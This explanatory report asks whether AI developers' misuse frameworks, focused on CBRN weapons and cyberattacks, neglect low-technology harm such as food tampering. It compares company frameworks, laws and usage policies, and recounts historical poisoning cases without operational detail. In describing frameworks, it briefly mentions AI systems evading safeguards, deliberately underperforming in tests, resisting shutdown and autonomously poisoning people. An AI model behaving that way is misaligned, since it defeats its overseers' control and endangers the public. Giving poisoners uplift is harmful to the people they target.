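# AI misuse and low-technology mass harm: what food tampering shows about threat models limited to CBRN

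## What counts as low-technology mass harm, and why the boundary of CBRN matters

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish policies on the misuse they fear most, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. But terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and ordinary explosives, according to *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense by the defence analyst Ryan Brobst. Other attackers have used fire, vehicles or poisoned food.

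Critics think that developers and lawmakers give these simple attacks too little weight. Deliberate food contamination is a good test of that criticism because the method is old and simple, but the contaminant is usually a chemical or a germ, which puts it at the edge of what the policies cover.

### Threat models and uplift

A misuse threat model describes who might use an AI system to cause harm, by what general route, and how badly. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a "threat profile" into four parts: the actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, the relevance of the AI model's abilities to each task, and the resulting harm. For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

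NIST points out that harm to the public often requires a series of steps, and that a model may help with only some of them. In a poisoning, a model might supply information or help with a plan, but it cannot physically handle anything. Controls on physical materials may therefore affect the real risk more than anything about the model. The step that most limits whether an attack happens or succeeds is its bottleneck, and much of the disagreement in this subject is about what the bottleneck is. It could be knowledge, materials, or the fact that very few people want to do such a thing.

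Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm. The baseline is what that person could do without the system, for example with a search engine. Organisations set the baseline differently. NIST tells developers to take account of the tools that threat actors already have, including existing AI models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, measures uplift to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons.

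The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose a new model is exactly as useful to an attacker as last year's model. It adds nothing against NIST's baseline, but both models may add a great deal compared with the tools of 2021. A moving baseline can therefore miss a large total increase made up of steps that each look negligible. A fixed baseline avoids this, but over time it becomes less useful for measuring what any single release changes.

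People can already learn how to carry out simple attacks without AI, which is the usual reason for thinking that AI adds little to them. That reason is decent but incomplete. NIST counts it as new risk when attacks become more frequent, cheaper or more effective. Brobst names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes of failed terrorist attacks, so AI could help people carry out even simple attacks, though how much it helps is an empirical question.

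### Why developers began with weapons of mass destruction

Severity is the main reason threat models focus on CBRN. OpenAI puts biological tests first because of "the higher potential severity of biological threats". CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains that conventional weapons have local effects, whereas an engineered pathogen can copy itself and spread around the world.

Another argument for the CBRN boundary rests on expertise. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons, and it sets a threshold at AI systems that could substitute for that expertise. If expertise is the main barrier, such a system could put these weapons within reach of many more people. The same argument does not obviously apply to vehicle attacks.

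Governments reasoned similarly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, defined the AI models of most concern partly by whether they could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, and it listed that danger first. Company policies are similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that every policy it studied set capability thresholds, and its examples included biological weapons and cyberattacks.

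Critics of this focus mostly accept the case for it. Brobst describes the attention to mass-destruction threats as "laudable and understandable", but he objects that developers look at the magnitude of threats and neglect their probability. He notes that no radiological or nuclear terrorist attack has yet occurred. Juelich, a terrorism researcher interviewed in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, makes the related point that talk of chemical and biological catastrophe draws attention away from what extremist groups already do with AI.

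### Low-sophistication mass harm

Low-technology mass harm is deliberate injury to many people by means that need no advanced science or rare equipment. Examples include arson, vehicle attacks, shootings and simple explosives. Food tampering, the deliberate contamination of food or drink to harm, frighten or extort people, is another example.

The definition depends on the means of attack, not on how well the attack is planned, so outcomes can vary widely. The San Bernardino attack of 2015 killed 14 people and the Paris attacks of the same year killed 130, a difference Breaking Defense attributes largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. Some of these attacks are fairly sophisticated in the ordinary sense, but they still belong in the category because the large ones are hard to carry out more for organisational reasons than scientific ones. The boundary is blurred, especially for explosives,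 because a large device requires some technical skill.

### Where CBRN ends

Whether putting a common poison in food counts as a CBRN attack depends on the definition. A broad European definition, recorded in the online glossary CIPedia, includes harm to society from the "accidental or deliberate release" of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents. That wording covers the poisoned food, but it also covers a leaking chemical tanker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers more narrowly to "biological or chemical weapons", a phrase few people would use for a poisoned meal.

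The CBRN label combines three criteria: what the substance is, whether it amounts to a weapon, and how many people it could hurt. The CBRN category in OpenAI's later framework covers accidents as well as attacks, and includes "related weapons or materials", which is broad enough to include a poison in food. But the framework is concerned with severe harm, and its marker for that is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Anthropic restricts its thresholds to chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. In practice, then, "chemical" in these documents means something close to very large-scale chemical harm. Food tampering plainly meets the substance criterion, but it is doubtful whether it counts as a weapon, and it usually harms too few people to qualify.

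Germs raise the same problem. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in a small Oregon town with salmonella, as practice for disrupting a local election. This was a biological attack by substance, but it fell far short of 50 deaths. RSIS's *Food Terrorism* (2009), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, puts the reported number of injured at 751 and says that, if this was bioterrorism, it was "not a very successful one".

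The boundary of CBRN matters because developers assign staff and tests by category. Brobst observes that AI companies have hired CBRN specialists and funded CBRN organisations, with a "relative dearth" of such work on conventional threats. Coverage is uneven even within CBRN. An article in Time argues that building a chemical weapon involves entirely different technical steps from building a virus and so needs its own safety tests. It criticises some companies for publishing tests for pandemic risk without saying whether the same models could aid chemical or improvised explosive attacks. A harm outside CBRN may still break a company's rules, but it is less likely to get specialist testing before a model's release. Anthropic, for example, leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

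Some bodies write CBRNE, where the E stands for explosives. According to one official definition in CIPedia, certain high-yield explosives were added in response to "the weaponization of hazardous and dangerous goods". The European Commission uses the longer form in its official *EU Glossary on Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosive risks* (Goulart de Medeiros, Lequarre and colleagues, 2022), compiled for practitioners who manage and respond to such events. The grouping makes sense for responders, since a blast and a toxic release can both bring mass casualties and dangerous materials at one site. Adding explosives covers one kind of low-sophistication harm, but CBRNE still leaves out arson, vehicle attacks and guns, and it doesn't resolve the puzzle about poisoned food.

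### Tampering, fraud and accident

Contaminated food can injure thousands of people without anyone intending it. Specialists classify food contamination by whether it was deliberate and whether the person responsible meant to hurt anyone. Accidents meet neither criterion, while food tampering usually meets both, although an extortionist may want only to cause fear and get money.

Economically motivated adulteration, the secret alteration of food for profit, falls in between. Britain's Food Standards Agency describes it as intentional acts with unintentional harm. The best-known case is China's 2008 melamine scandal, in which an industrial chemical falsified the results of protein tests on dairy products. According to *An Analysis of the Severity of Food Safety Hazards*, six babies died and hundreds of thousands of infants fell ill.

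Fraud and poisoning call for different prevention because a fraudster, unlike a poisoner, wants customers to notice nothing and keep buying. The US Institute of Food Technologists' *Understanding and Combating Food Fraud* calls preventing fraud "very different" from preventing a terrorist who is intent on harm. Measures that protect food from deliberate contamination are called food defence, and US law separates them from measures against fraud. The rule described in FDA's *FSMA Final Rule for Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* covers acts intended to cause wide-scale harm to public health, and the agency addresses adulteration for profit in separate rules.

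People who write about the threat often blur these lines because the biggest numbers come from fraud and accident. The US Department of Homeland Security has cited experts who reason that a malicious person could reproduce major accidental outbreaks with worse results. RSIS calls this logic "spurious, at best" and takes the outbreaks as evidence of poor food safety. The department is partly right, because an accident does show how many people contaminated food can reach. But it doesn't show how often people try to cause such harm or whether someone who tried could succeed, and a misuse threat model needs both.

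### A scale of severity

Words like "mass" and "catastrophic" can describe events of vastly different sizes, so a rough scale is useful. Each level is defined by the number of victims in a single event, and deaths should be counted separately from injuries and illness.

| Level | Victims | Illustrations |
|---|---|---|
| Tens | 10 to 99 | San Bernardino attack, 2015: 14 killed |
| Hundreds | 100 to 999 | Oklahoma City bombing, 1995: 168 killed. Oregon salad bars, 1984: 751 reported injured |
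| Thousands | 1,000 to 999,999 | Industrial oil in Spanish cooking oil, 1981 (fraud): 800 killed, 20,000 injured. Melamine in Chinese milk, 2008 (fraud): six killed, hundreds of thousands ill |
| Millions | 1,000,000 or more | COVID-19 pandemic |

An event's level can depend on how its victims are counted. Most of the 751 victims in Oregon reported their illness a year later, when the authorities investigated; RSIS says that 45 people went to hospital at the time. The melamine case is in the thousands if we count illnesses, but would not reach the tens if we counted deaths. Both food cases in the thousands are frauds, but deliberate attacks by other means have also reached that level. The hijackings of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people.

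A severity threshold is the number of casualties or amount of damage above which a framework or law counts a harm as catastrophic. OpenAI's figure is 50 deaths. Anthropic's yardstick for novel weapons is an event with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophe. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of tens of thousands, so whether food tampering could be "catastrophic" depends on which document is used.

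### Three questions in one

The complaint that AI developers neglect simple attacks contains three separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

Whether these harms are covered at all depends on companies' written policies and their practice. A company may leave food tampering out of its policy on catastrophic risk and still forbid it in its ordinary terms of use.

Whether threat models give low-technology attacks too little weight depends partly on expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its harm, summed over possible events. Some invented figures show why intuition is a poor guide to it. Suppose that would-be attackers make ten simple attempts a year, that each success injures 50 people, and that AI raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent. AI then adds 50 injuries a year. If AI also raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that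 kills a million people from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, it adds an average of ten deaths a year. If the chance rises to 1 in 1,000 instead, AI adds 990. The part of expected harm that comes from such rare, very large events is called tail risk, and in this example the comparison depends on a small probability that nobody can observe directly.

Brobst thinks AI developers are the right people to act, and wants them to give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN. But even when a harm is serious and neglected, others may be better placed to defend against it. The US food defence rule puts its duties on food companies, some 3,400 firms with 9,800 facilities, even though the FDA considers such attacks unlikely. Those firms can protect food against a poisoner who has never used an AI system. AI developers can't, though unlike food companies they can see some of what people ask their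 models.

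## What company frameworks and laws cover

AI developers publish two kinds of rules about misuse. Safety frameworks cover catastrophic harm and can require a company to add safeguards to a model or withhold it from release. Usage policies cover other misuse by customers, and companies enforce them mainly by blocking answers and closing accounts. California, New York and the European Union have added legal duties that resemble the safety frameworks.

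Asking an AI model for help contaminating food would break any ordinary usage policy. Whether the frameworks and laws also cover the case depends on the number of victims, the means of attack and how much the model contributed. These documents are decent evidence of which harms companies prioritize, because listing a harm commits the company to testing for it. But the evidence is incomplete, since a company can work on a harm without listing it.

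### OpenAI's five criteria

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, tracks three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these capabilities whenever it releases a covered model. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before release. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development.

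Meeting these commitments can take substantial resources. In September 2026 a model called Astra became the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the journalist Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Developers therefore have a practical reason to track few areas.

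The list includes only areas that create a risk meeting five criteria. To see how the criteria work, suppose someone deliberately contaminates food after getting advice from an AI model, and 200 people fall ill, a few of whom die.

| Criterion | What it requires | The case with 200 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm | Fails as written, because the harm is too small to count as severe |
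| Measurable | Tests of capability that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Fails by a factor of about ten, even if every victim is gravely injured |
| Net new | An outcome out of reach, at that scale or cost or for that attacker, with the tools of 2021 | Fails in most versions |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Passes |

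The severity criterion most clearly excludes the case. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that other parts of its safety work deal with many smaller harms. The framework therefore implies that other parts of the company should handle 200 poisonings, not that they are unimportant.

The definition of severe harm does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so small attacks could arguably add up to it. Fifty attacks that each gravely injured 200 people would make 10,000 victims. But the last criterion counts against including them, because most of the later harm would be avoidable. A company that learned of the first few attacks could change its model, and police and food companies could respond too, whereas a pandemic gives no such chance. This is a good reason to treat one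 sudden catastrophe differently from a run of small attacks, although it assumes that somebody notices the AI's part in the early ones.

OpenAI's net-new criterion depends partly on who the attacker is. The Oregon salad-bar attack shows that this sort of harm does not require frontier AI, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if a particular kind of attacker could not have achieved it before. A model might therefore meet the criterion if it let one incompetent person do what used to take an organised group, but it would not if it only led to more attacks by people who were already capable.

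OpenAI is somewhat inconsistent about frequency, which matters once an area is on its list but has little effect on whether the area is listed. For biology and chemistry, the harm it associates with the High threshold is a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known agents.

Knowledge is the easiest thing to test. A company could check whether a model gives accurate answers about contamination, but a high score would do little to predict the number of attacks if the main constraint is materials or the small number of people who want to poison strangers. Tests of biological knowledge have the same weakness, though it is milder if expertise is the main barrier to biological attacks.

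OpenAI applies its criteria to areas of capability, not to individual crimes, so whether food tampering is covered depends largely on how OpenAI defines those areas. Food tampering does not meet the criteria as an area of its own. But biology and chemistry already qualify because of what an engineered pathogen could do, and a poisoning is arguably a minor case within that area. Even then, it would probably fall short of the High threshold, because that threshold concerns models that help novices to "create known biological or chemical threats", and a person who uses an existing poison has not created one.

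OpenAI has excluded a harm on these grounds before. The first version of its framework tracked persuasion, but the company dropped it from version 2 because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to do much of the work of resisting manipulation, but denied that this lets the developer "off the hook". A similar argument could be made about food tampering, where food companies and the police have most of the means of prevention and the developer has some.

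OpenAI keeps a second list, "Research Categories", for dangers that do not meet all five criteria but may deserve attention later. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on it, so OpenAI fully tracks only the chemical and biological parts of CBRN. The other categories concern the behaviour of AI systems themselves, such as evading safeguards or deliberately underperforming in tests, and none covers conventional violence.

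The criteria may change. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but Astra's skill at cyberattacks prompted the rewrite, not concern about simple physical attacks.

### A lower threshold with much the same categories

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower severity threshold than the company's earlier Preparedness Framework but covers nearly the same categories. OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework in May to explain how the company meets new laws, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is at least 40 times lower than the old one for deaths and at least 200 times lower for damage.

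On numbers alone, many conventional attacks would now meet the threshold, including the Paris attacks of 2015 and the Oklahoma City bombing. But OpenAI's framework currently addresses only four categories of risk: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Using AI to plan a bombing, a shooting or an arson attack falls into none of them, however many people die, so lowering the threshold further would not bring these attacks under the framework.

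Food tampering, by contrast, arguably belongs in the CBRN category but usually kills too few people. The case with 200 victims and a few deaths would fall below the threshold of 50. OpenAI gives that figure as one example of severe harm rather than a strict minimum, so the company could treat a smaller event as severe.

Within CBRN, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by how much they help. Models in the lowest tier give at most minor uplift over public information or search engines. Models in the middle tier help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A model in the top tier can help an expert develop a new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. Advice about a simple poisoning would normally seem to fit the lowest tier, since the attacker could find much the same advice elsewhere.

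The loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An AI agent that poisoned people on its own initiative would fall inside the framework even if its method was crude, but a person who did the same thing with the model's advice might not. Treating the two cases differently makes sense if the aim is to catch dangers that only AI creates, though the harm to the victims is the same.

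OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a useful precedent for people who want safety frameworks to cover low-technology harm. The company includes manipulation in its framework while admitting that its methods for assessing it are at an early stage. It thinks monitoring after release is a better response to many of these risks than testing before release. A framework can therefore include a harm that has no good capability test, which weakens one objection to including food tampering.

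### Anthropic's thresholds and its advice to governments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a higher bar still. In version 3.4, effective from July 2026, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, and its examples are threats to human existence and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deliberately avoids using definitions from particular laws, which it addresses in separate documents. No case of food contamination, including the Chinese melamine fraud, has come close to destabilising global systems.

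Two of the policy's four thresholds concern misuse for chemical or biological weapons. The lower one applies to AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and deploy them. The higher one covers new kinds of weapon. Its scenario is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, for whom the model would fill the role of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The other two thresholds cover AI systems that might carry out sabotage and AI that automates research.

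The lower threshold comes closer to covering a poisoner than OpenAI's does, because it includes obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as creating one. But it applies only to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which a poisoned meal does not have.

Anthropic has made its misuse thresholds more specific over time. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), a March 2025 version added a threshold for CBRN development by moderately resourced states. The current thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons. In May 2026 the company revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". This precision makes the thresholds easier to test against, but it also moves the policy further from covering ordinary violence.

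A company can take a risk seriously without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company runs real-time safeguards against them and a programme that loosens restrictions for vetted security workers. Cyberattacks are also one of the risks it most wants governments to regulate.

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, offers policy advice to governments, mainly the US federal government. It proposes legal duties for the largest developers in four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic chose these areas because the harm is severe, hard to reverse and "plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems in the near term". It expects the list to change as knowledge improves.

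Chemical weapons are absent from the list, although they appear in Anthropic's policy. The company gives no separate reason for the omission where it sets out the list. Its reversibility test may explain it, since a chemical release stops spreading while an epidemic can keep growing. OpenAI uses similar reasoning to prioritize biological tests over chemical ones. Crimes that use a common poison have no realistic chance of being listed if chemical weapons are not.

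Developers would legally have to test for the four listed risks, publish the results and bring in independent evaluators. A government agency could act against a company if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four areas. If a model was useful to poisoners but passed the evaluation in all four areas, the agency would have no grounds to restrict it, as long as the developer had tested and reported as required.

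The proposed duty to report incidents probably wouldn't cover a large AI-assisted poisoning either. Developers would have 15 days to report any harm that results from a catastrophic risk, which Anthropic describes as a risk of "significant death, injury, or damage" without repeating the four areas. That wording alone might cover the poisoning, but Anthropic also recommends following California's definition, which restricts the means of attack.

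The proposal would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds suit dangers that only the most capable models create, but they are a poor fit for simple attacks, because an attacker who needs only simple advice can get it without a frontier model.

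The chief executive's writing reflects the same priorities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards, and his examples are a cyberattack and a biological weapon. Two examples in an essay are weak evidence by themselves, but they match the company's formal documents.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the problem of shared ancestry

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation and expanded its discussion of models that might resist their operators' attempts to direct them or shut them down (Google DeepMind, 2025). For manipulation, the company looks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". The word "expected" brings in probability, which critics accuse developers of neglecting, but "at severe scale" leaves out harms that are frequent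 and small.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 concentrated on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI adopted nearly the same four criteria and added a requirement that the risk be measurable. Meta also asked whether its model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. A low-technology attack fails that test almost by definition, because the attacker has other ways to carry it out.

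The companies' frameworks are similar partly because the companies have read one another's documents. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria and that some of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Its later framework draws on the idea of responsible scaling policies, which OpenAI credits to METR. The four companies may all be right that CBRN and cyberattacks matter most, but their agreement should not count as four independent judgements.

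The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 specialists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides malicious use into four parts: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. The first part covers ordinary crime, which the company frameworks do not, but it is mostly about scams, blackmail and abusive images. The report has no separate heading for conventional physical attacks.

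### What the laws define as catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The act defines such a risk by both size and means. On size, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. On means, the model must do one of the following:

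- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The poisoning with 200 victims could meet California's size threshold, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths, depending on how ill people became. If only people treated in hospital count as seriously injured, even the Oregon attack fell just short, with 45 people hospitalized.

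Food tampering fits poorly with the means of harm the act covers. Because a human poisoner who takes advice from a model stays in control throughout, the only category that could apply is expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. A regulator would have to argue that contaminated food is a weapon and that the advice was expert-level. The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form, which may be the biggest obstacle to covering a simple attack.

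An AI-assisted bombing on the scale of Oklahoma City would exceed the size threshold by even more, with more than three times the required number of deaths. It would still fall outside the definition because explosives are not among the listed means. This exclusion is less strange given that criminal law already applies to the bomber and SB 53 regulates only what developers must plan for and disclose. Still, a company can comply fully with the catastrophic-risk provisions without examining whether its models help bombers.

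New York's legislature set slightly different limits in the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025. The act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This version did not require expert-level assistance, so a poisoning with 200 serious injuries could have qualified if a court accepted that the poison was a chemical weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

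On wording alone, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering poisoned food than either American law does. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to satisfy the code, and the two documents name the same four risks. The framework also adopts the code's broad description of CBRN, which includes accidents and materials. The code's description sets no minimum number of deaths.

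However, the code singles out models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the damage they can do. Simple attacks already have low technical barriers, so a company could reasonably conclude that its model changes little, unless it had evidence that AI helps with planning and logistics as well as chemistry.

Companies that follow the code must also look for risks beyond the four it names, including risks to public health and public security. The code is the only one of these legal texts that could cover vehicle attacks or arson without an amendment. But the AI Act limits the search to risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. Old methods of attack are hard to fit under the first condition for the same reason that they are hard to fit under OpenAI's "net new" condition.

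### The rules below the frameworks

Usage policies have none of these limits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to facilitate "any act of violence or intimidation" against people, animals or property. Other clauses forbid extortion and the development of explosives or dangerous materials. The clause on critical infrastructure lists water treatment and emergency services as examples, but not food. A poisoner would still break the rule on violence. The policy sets no minimum number of victims, so a plan to poison even one person violates it.

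A team at Anthropic monitors use and can warn customers, restrict what they do, or suspend or close their accounts. In some areas, automatic safeguards block answers as the model produces them. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also include tests beyond catastrophic risks, for misuse that the Usage Policy forbids, such as fraud and inciting violence. This is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' complaint, that harms outside CBRN and cyberattacks get no attention.

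These policies also respond to actual misuse. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the version in force since November draws on a year of observed misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, which the company had described in a threat intelligence report. If customers began asking for help with poisonings, the company could revise these rules at the next annual update or sooner. A catastrophic-risk framework has to work differently because, as OpenAI points out, some safeguards have to guard against harms that have never happened. There is no record of misuse to learn from in those cases.

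Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids food tampering, but its weakness is that outsiders can't easily tell how reliably the company's models refuse to help with it. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to dedicated filters, rewards for people who find flaws in them, and continual attempts by its own testers to break them. It publishes a report every three to six months on the catastrophic risk that remains. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its protections are hard to get around. The Usage Policy sets no comparable standard for ordinary violence.

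Banning an account ends a person's access to one company's models, but the person can still use other models and any advice they already have. Bans matter least for the simplest attacks, which require little advice.

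## Case reports of food tampering and adulteration

People poisoned food for money, for revenge and to influence a local election long before AI models could advise them. The best-documented cases record who the poisoners were, how many people they harmed and how the poisoning was discovered. Most death tolls are low. The deadliest deliberate poisoning described here killed at least seven people, far below the 50 deaths that OpenAI gives as a marker of severe harm, though another made 751 people ill. The largest tolls come from traders who sold unsafe food for profit without intending to hurt anyone.

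### The Tylenol killings and the origin of tamper-evident packaging

Modern tampering rules began after someone poisoned capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller. In the autumn of 1982, at least seven people in the Chicago area died after taking the capsules, including three members of one family. Within about a day of the first deaths, local officials compared what the victims had done in their last hours and found that all of them had taken Tylenol.

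Nobody knows who committed the Tylenol poisonings or why. James Lewis, an accountant, wrote to the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, and demanded $1 million to stop the killing. A court convicted him of extortion and he spent about 12 years in prison, but prosecutors never charged him with the poisonings, and he died in 2023. His letter is not enough to classify the poisonings as extortion, because an opportunist who had no part in them could have sent it after reading the news.

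Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles. In November 1982 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring tamper-resistant packaging for most non-prescription medicines, with a seal or other barrier that would show customers if somebody had opened the product. The agency later changed the term to "tamper-evident", which is more accurate because a seal can warn customers but can't stop a determined person. Congress made tampering with consumer products, including food, a federal crime in 1983. The packaging rules did not cover food in general, but many food companies adopted seals voluntarily.

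The killings continued after manufacturers introduced seals. In 1986 another poisoned Tylenol capsule killed a woman in New York State, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling non-prescription medicines in capsules. The same year Stella Nickell, of Washington State, poisoned capsules of a rival painkiller, killing her husband, whose life she had insured, and a stranger named Sue Snow. Doctors had attributed her husband's death to natural causes, and investigators recognised it as murder only after Snow died. In 1988 Nickell became the first person convicted under the new tampering law and received a 90-year sentence.

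Nickell's case first looked like a random attack on the public, but her motive was an insurance payout. This complicates a misuse threat model, because the poisoning of the public may reveal very little about the poisoner's motive.

### An election in Oregon

The Rajneeshee poisonings of 1984 had a political motive. The group had built a commune in Wasco County, Oregon, and in late 1983 it lost a fight to incorporate the settlement as a city. Its leaders then set out to control the county government, according to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*. They planned to bring in thousands of homeless people from cities across the United States and register them as voters, and they hoped to make other residents too sick to vote. The Oregon History Project attributes the outbreak to Ma Anand Sheela, the guru's secretary, and identifies the goal as winning two seats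 on the county commission.

*Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* (Torok, Tauxe and colleagues, 1997) describes an outbreak in an Oregon county that was recognized well before anyone could show it was a crime. The state's public health department began receiving reports of stomach illness in September 1984. Investigators compared restaurant customers and employees who had fallen ill with those who had not, to find out which exposures were associated with illness. This is the standard way to trace an outbreak, and it can identify the food responsible, but it can't show whether anyone contaminated that food on purpose. Torok and colleagues present the case as an example of how hard it is to investigate an outbreak that somebody caused intentionally.

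Federal investigators at first blamed restaurant workers' hygiene. About four months after the outbreak, the local congressman, Jim Weaver, accused the Rajneeshees in a speech to the House of Representatives. Food Safety News notes that the speech contradicted the official findings. His accusation was confirmed only in the autumn of 1985, when the guru publicly accused Sheela and her circle of the poisoning and police searched the commune. Sheela pleaded guilty to attempted murder and assault in 1986.

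For about a year, officials classified the largest deliberate food poisoning among these cases, measured by confirmed illnesses, as an accident. They corrected the record because the attackers fell out with one another. Better laboratory work might eventually have shown that the poisoning was deliberate.

The group did not win the seats it sought. Watchdog groups called for a fraud investigation into the voter drive, and the commune then abandoned hundreds of the homeless recruits in Portland and in The Dalles, the town where the poisonings took place. National policy barely changed at the time. According to Food Safety News, few people outside Oregon paid much attention until the anthrax letters of 2001 made bioterrorism a national concern. The next year, Congress passed a bioterrorism law that required food facilities to register with the FDA and gave the agency more access to their records.

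### Workers with a grievance

A few employees who resented their bosses have contaminated food. In early 2003, customers of a supermarket near Grand Rapids, Michigan, reported feeling ill soon after eating its ground beef. The supermarket recalled the meat, and laboratory tests found a toxic chemical in it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 92 people who had fallen ill, none of whom died. An employee had contaminated the meat, reportedly to get his supervisor into trouble. A federal court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

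A larger case came to light in Japan at the end of 2013. A contract worker at a frozen food company, Aqli Foods, contaminated some of its products because he was angry about his pay. Customers began complaining about the food in November, but the company did not announce a recall until late December. The recall covered more than six million packages. A court sentenced the worker to three and a half years in prison, senior managers resigned, and the company installed more cameras.

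More than 2,000 people told the authorities or the company that the Japanese food had made them ill. These were complaints, not diagnoses, and a recall of that size reaches millions of households in midwinter, when many people have upset stomachs for other reasons. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the attack poisoned more people than the one in Oregon. Michigan's count of 92 is much more reliable because health officials defined who counted as a case.

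Neither worker seems to have cared much who ate the food. Their quarrel was with an employer, and customers were hurt as a result. Most threat models describe a terrorist, and a search for extremist beliefs would miss attackers like these. The FDA's 2016 food defence rule, however, requires the companies it covers to consider an attacker who works for them.

### Extortion

Extortionists threaten customers to frighten a company. In the best-known campaign, a gang in Japan calling itself the Monster with 21 Faces kidnapped the president of the confectioner Ezaki Glico in 1984 and then threatened to poison the company's sweets. It later targeted a rival firm, Morinaga. Police found poisoned sweets in shops, with labels warning of the danger. Nobody is known to have died from eating them.

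The labels fit a motive of extortion, since a gang that wants a company to pay has to make its threat believable but has no obvious reason to kill customers. Glico and Morinaga still lost heavily, because shops removed their products and people stopped buying them. The gang announced in August 1985 that it was giving up, and the police never identified its members. In 1987, Japan's parliament passed a law specifically against poisoning food on sale.

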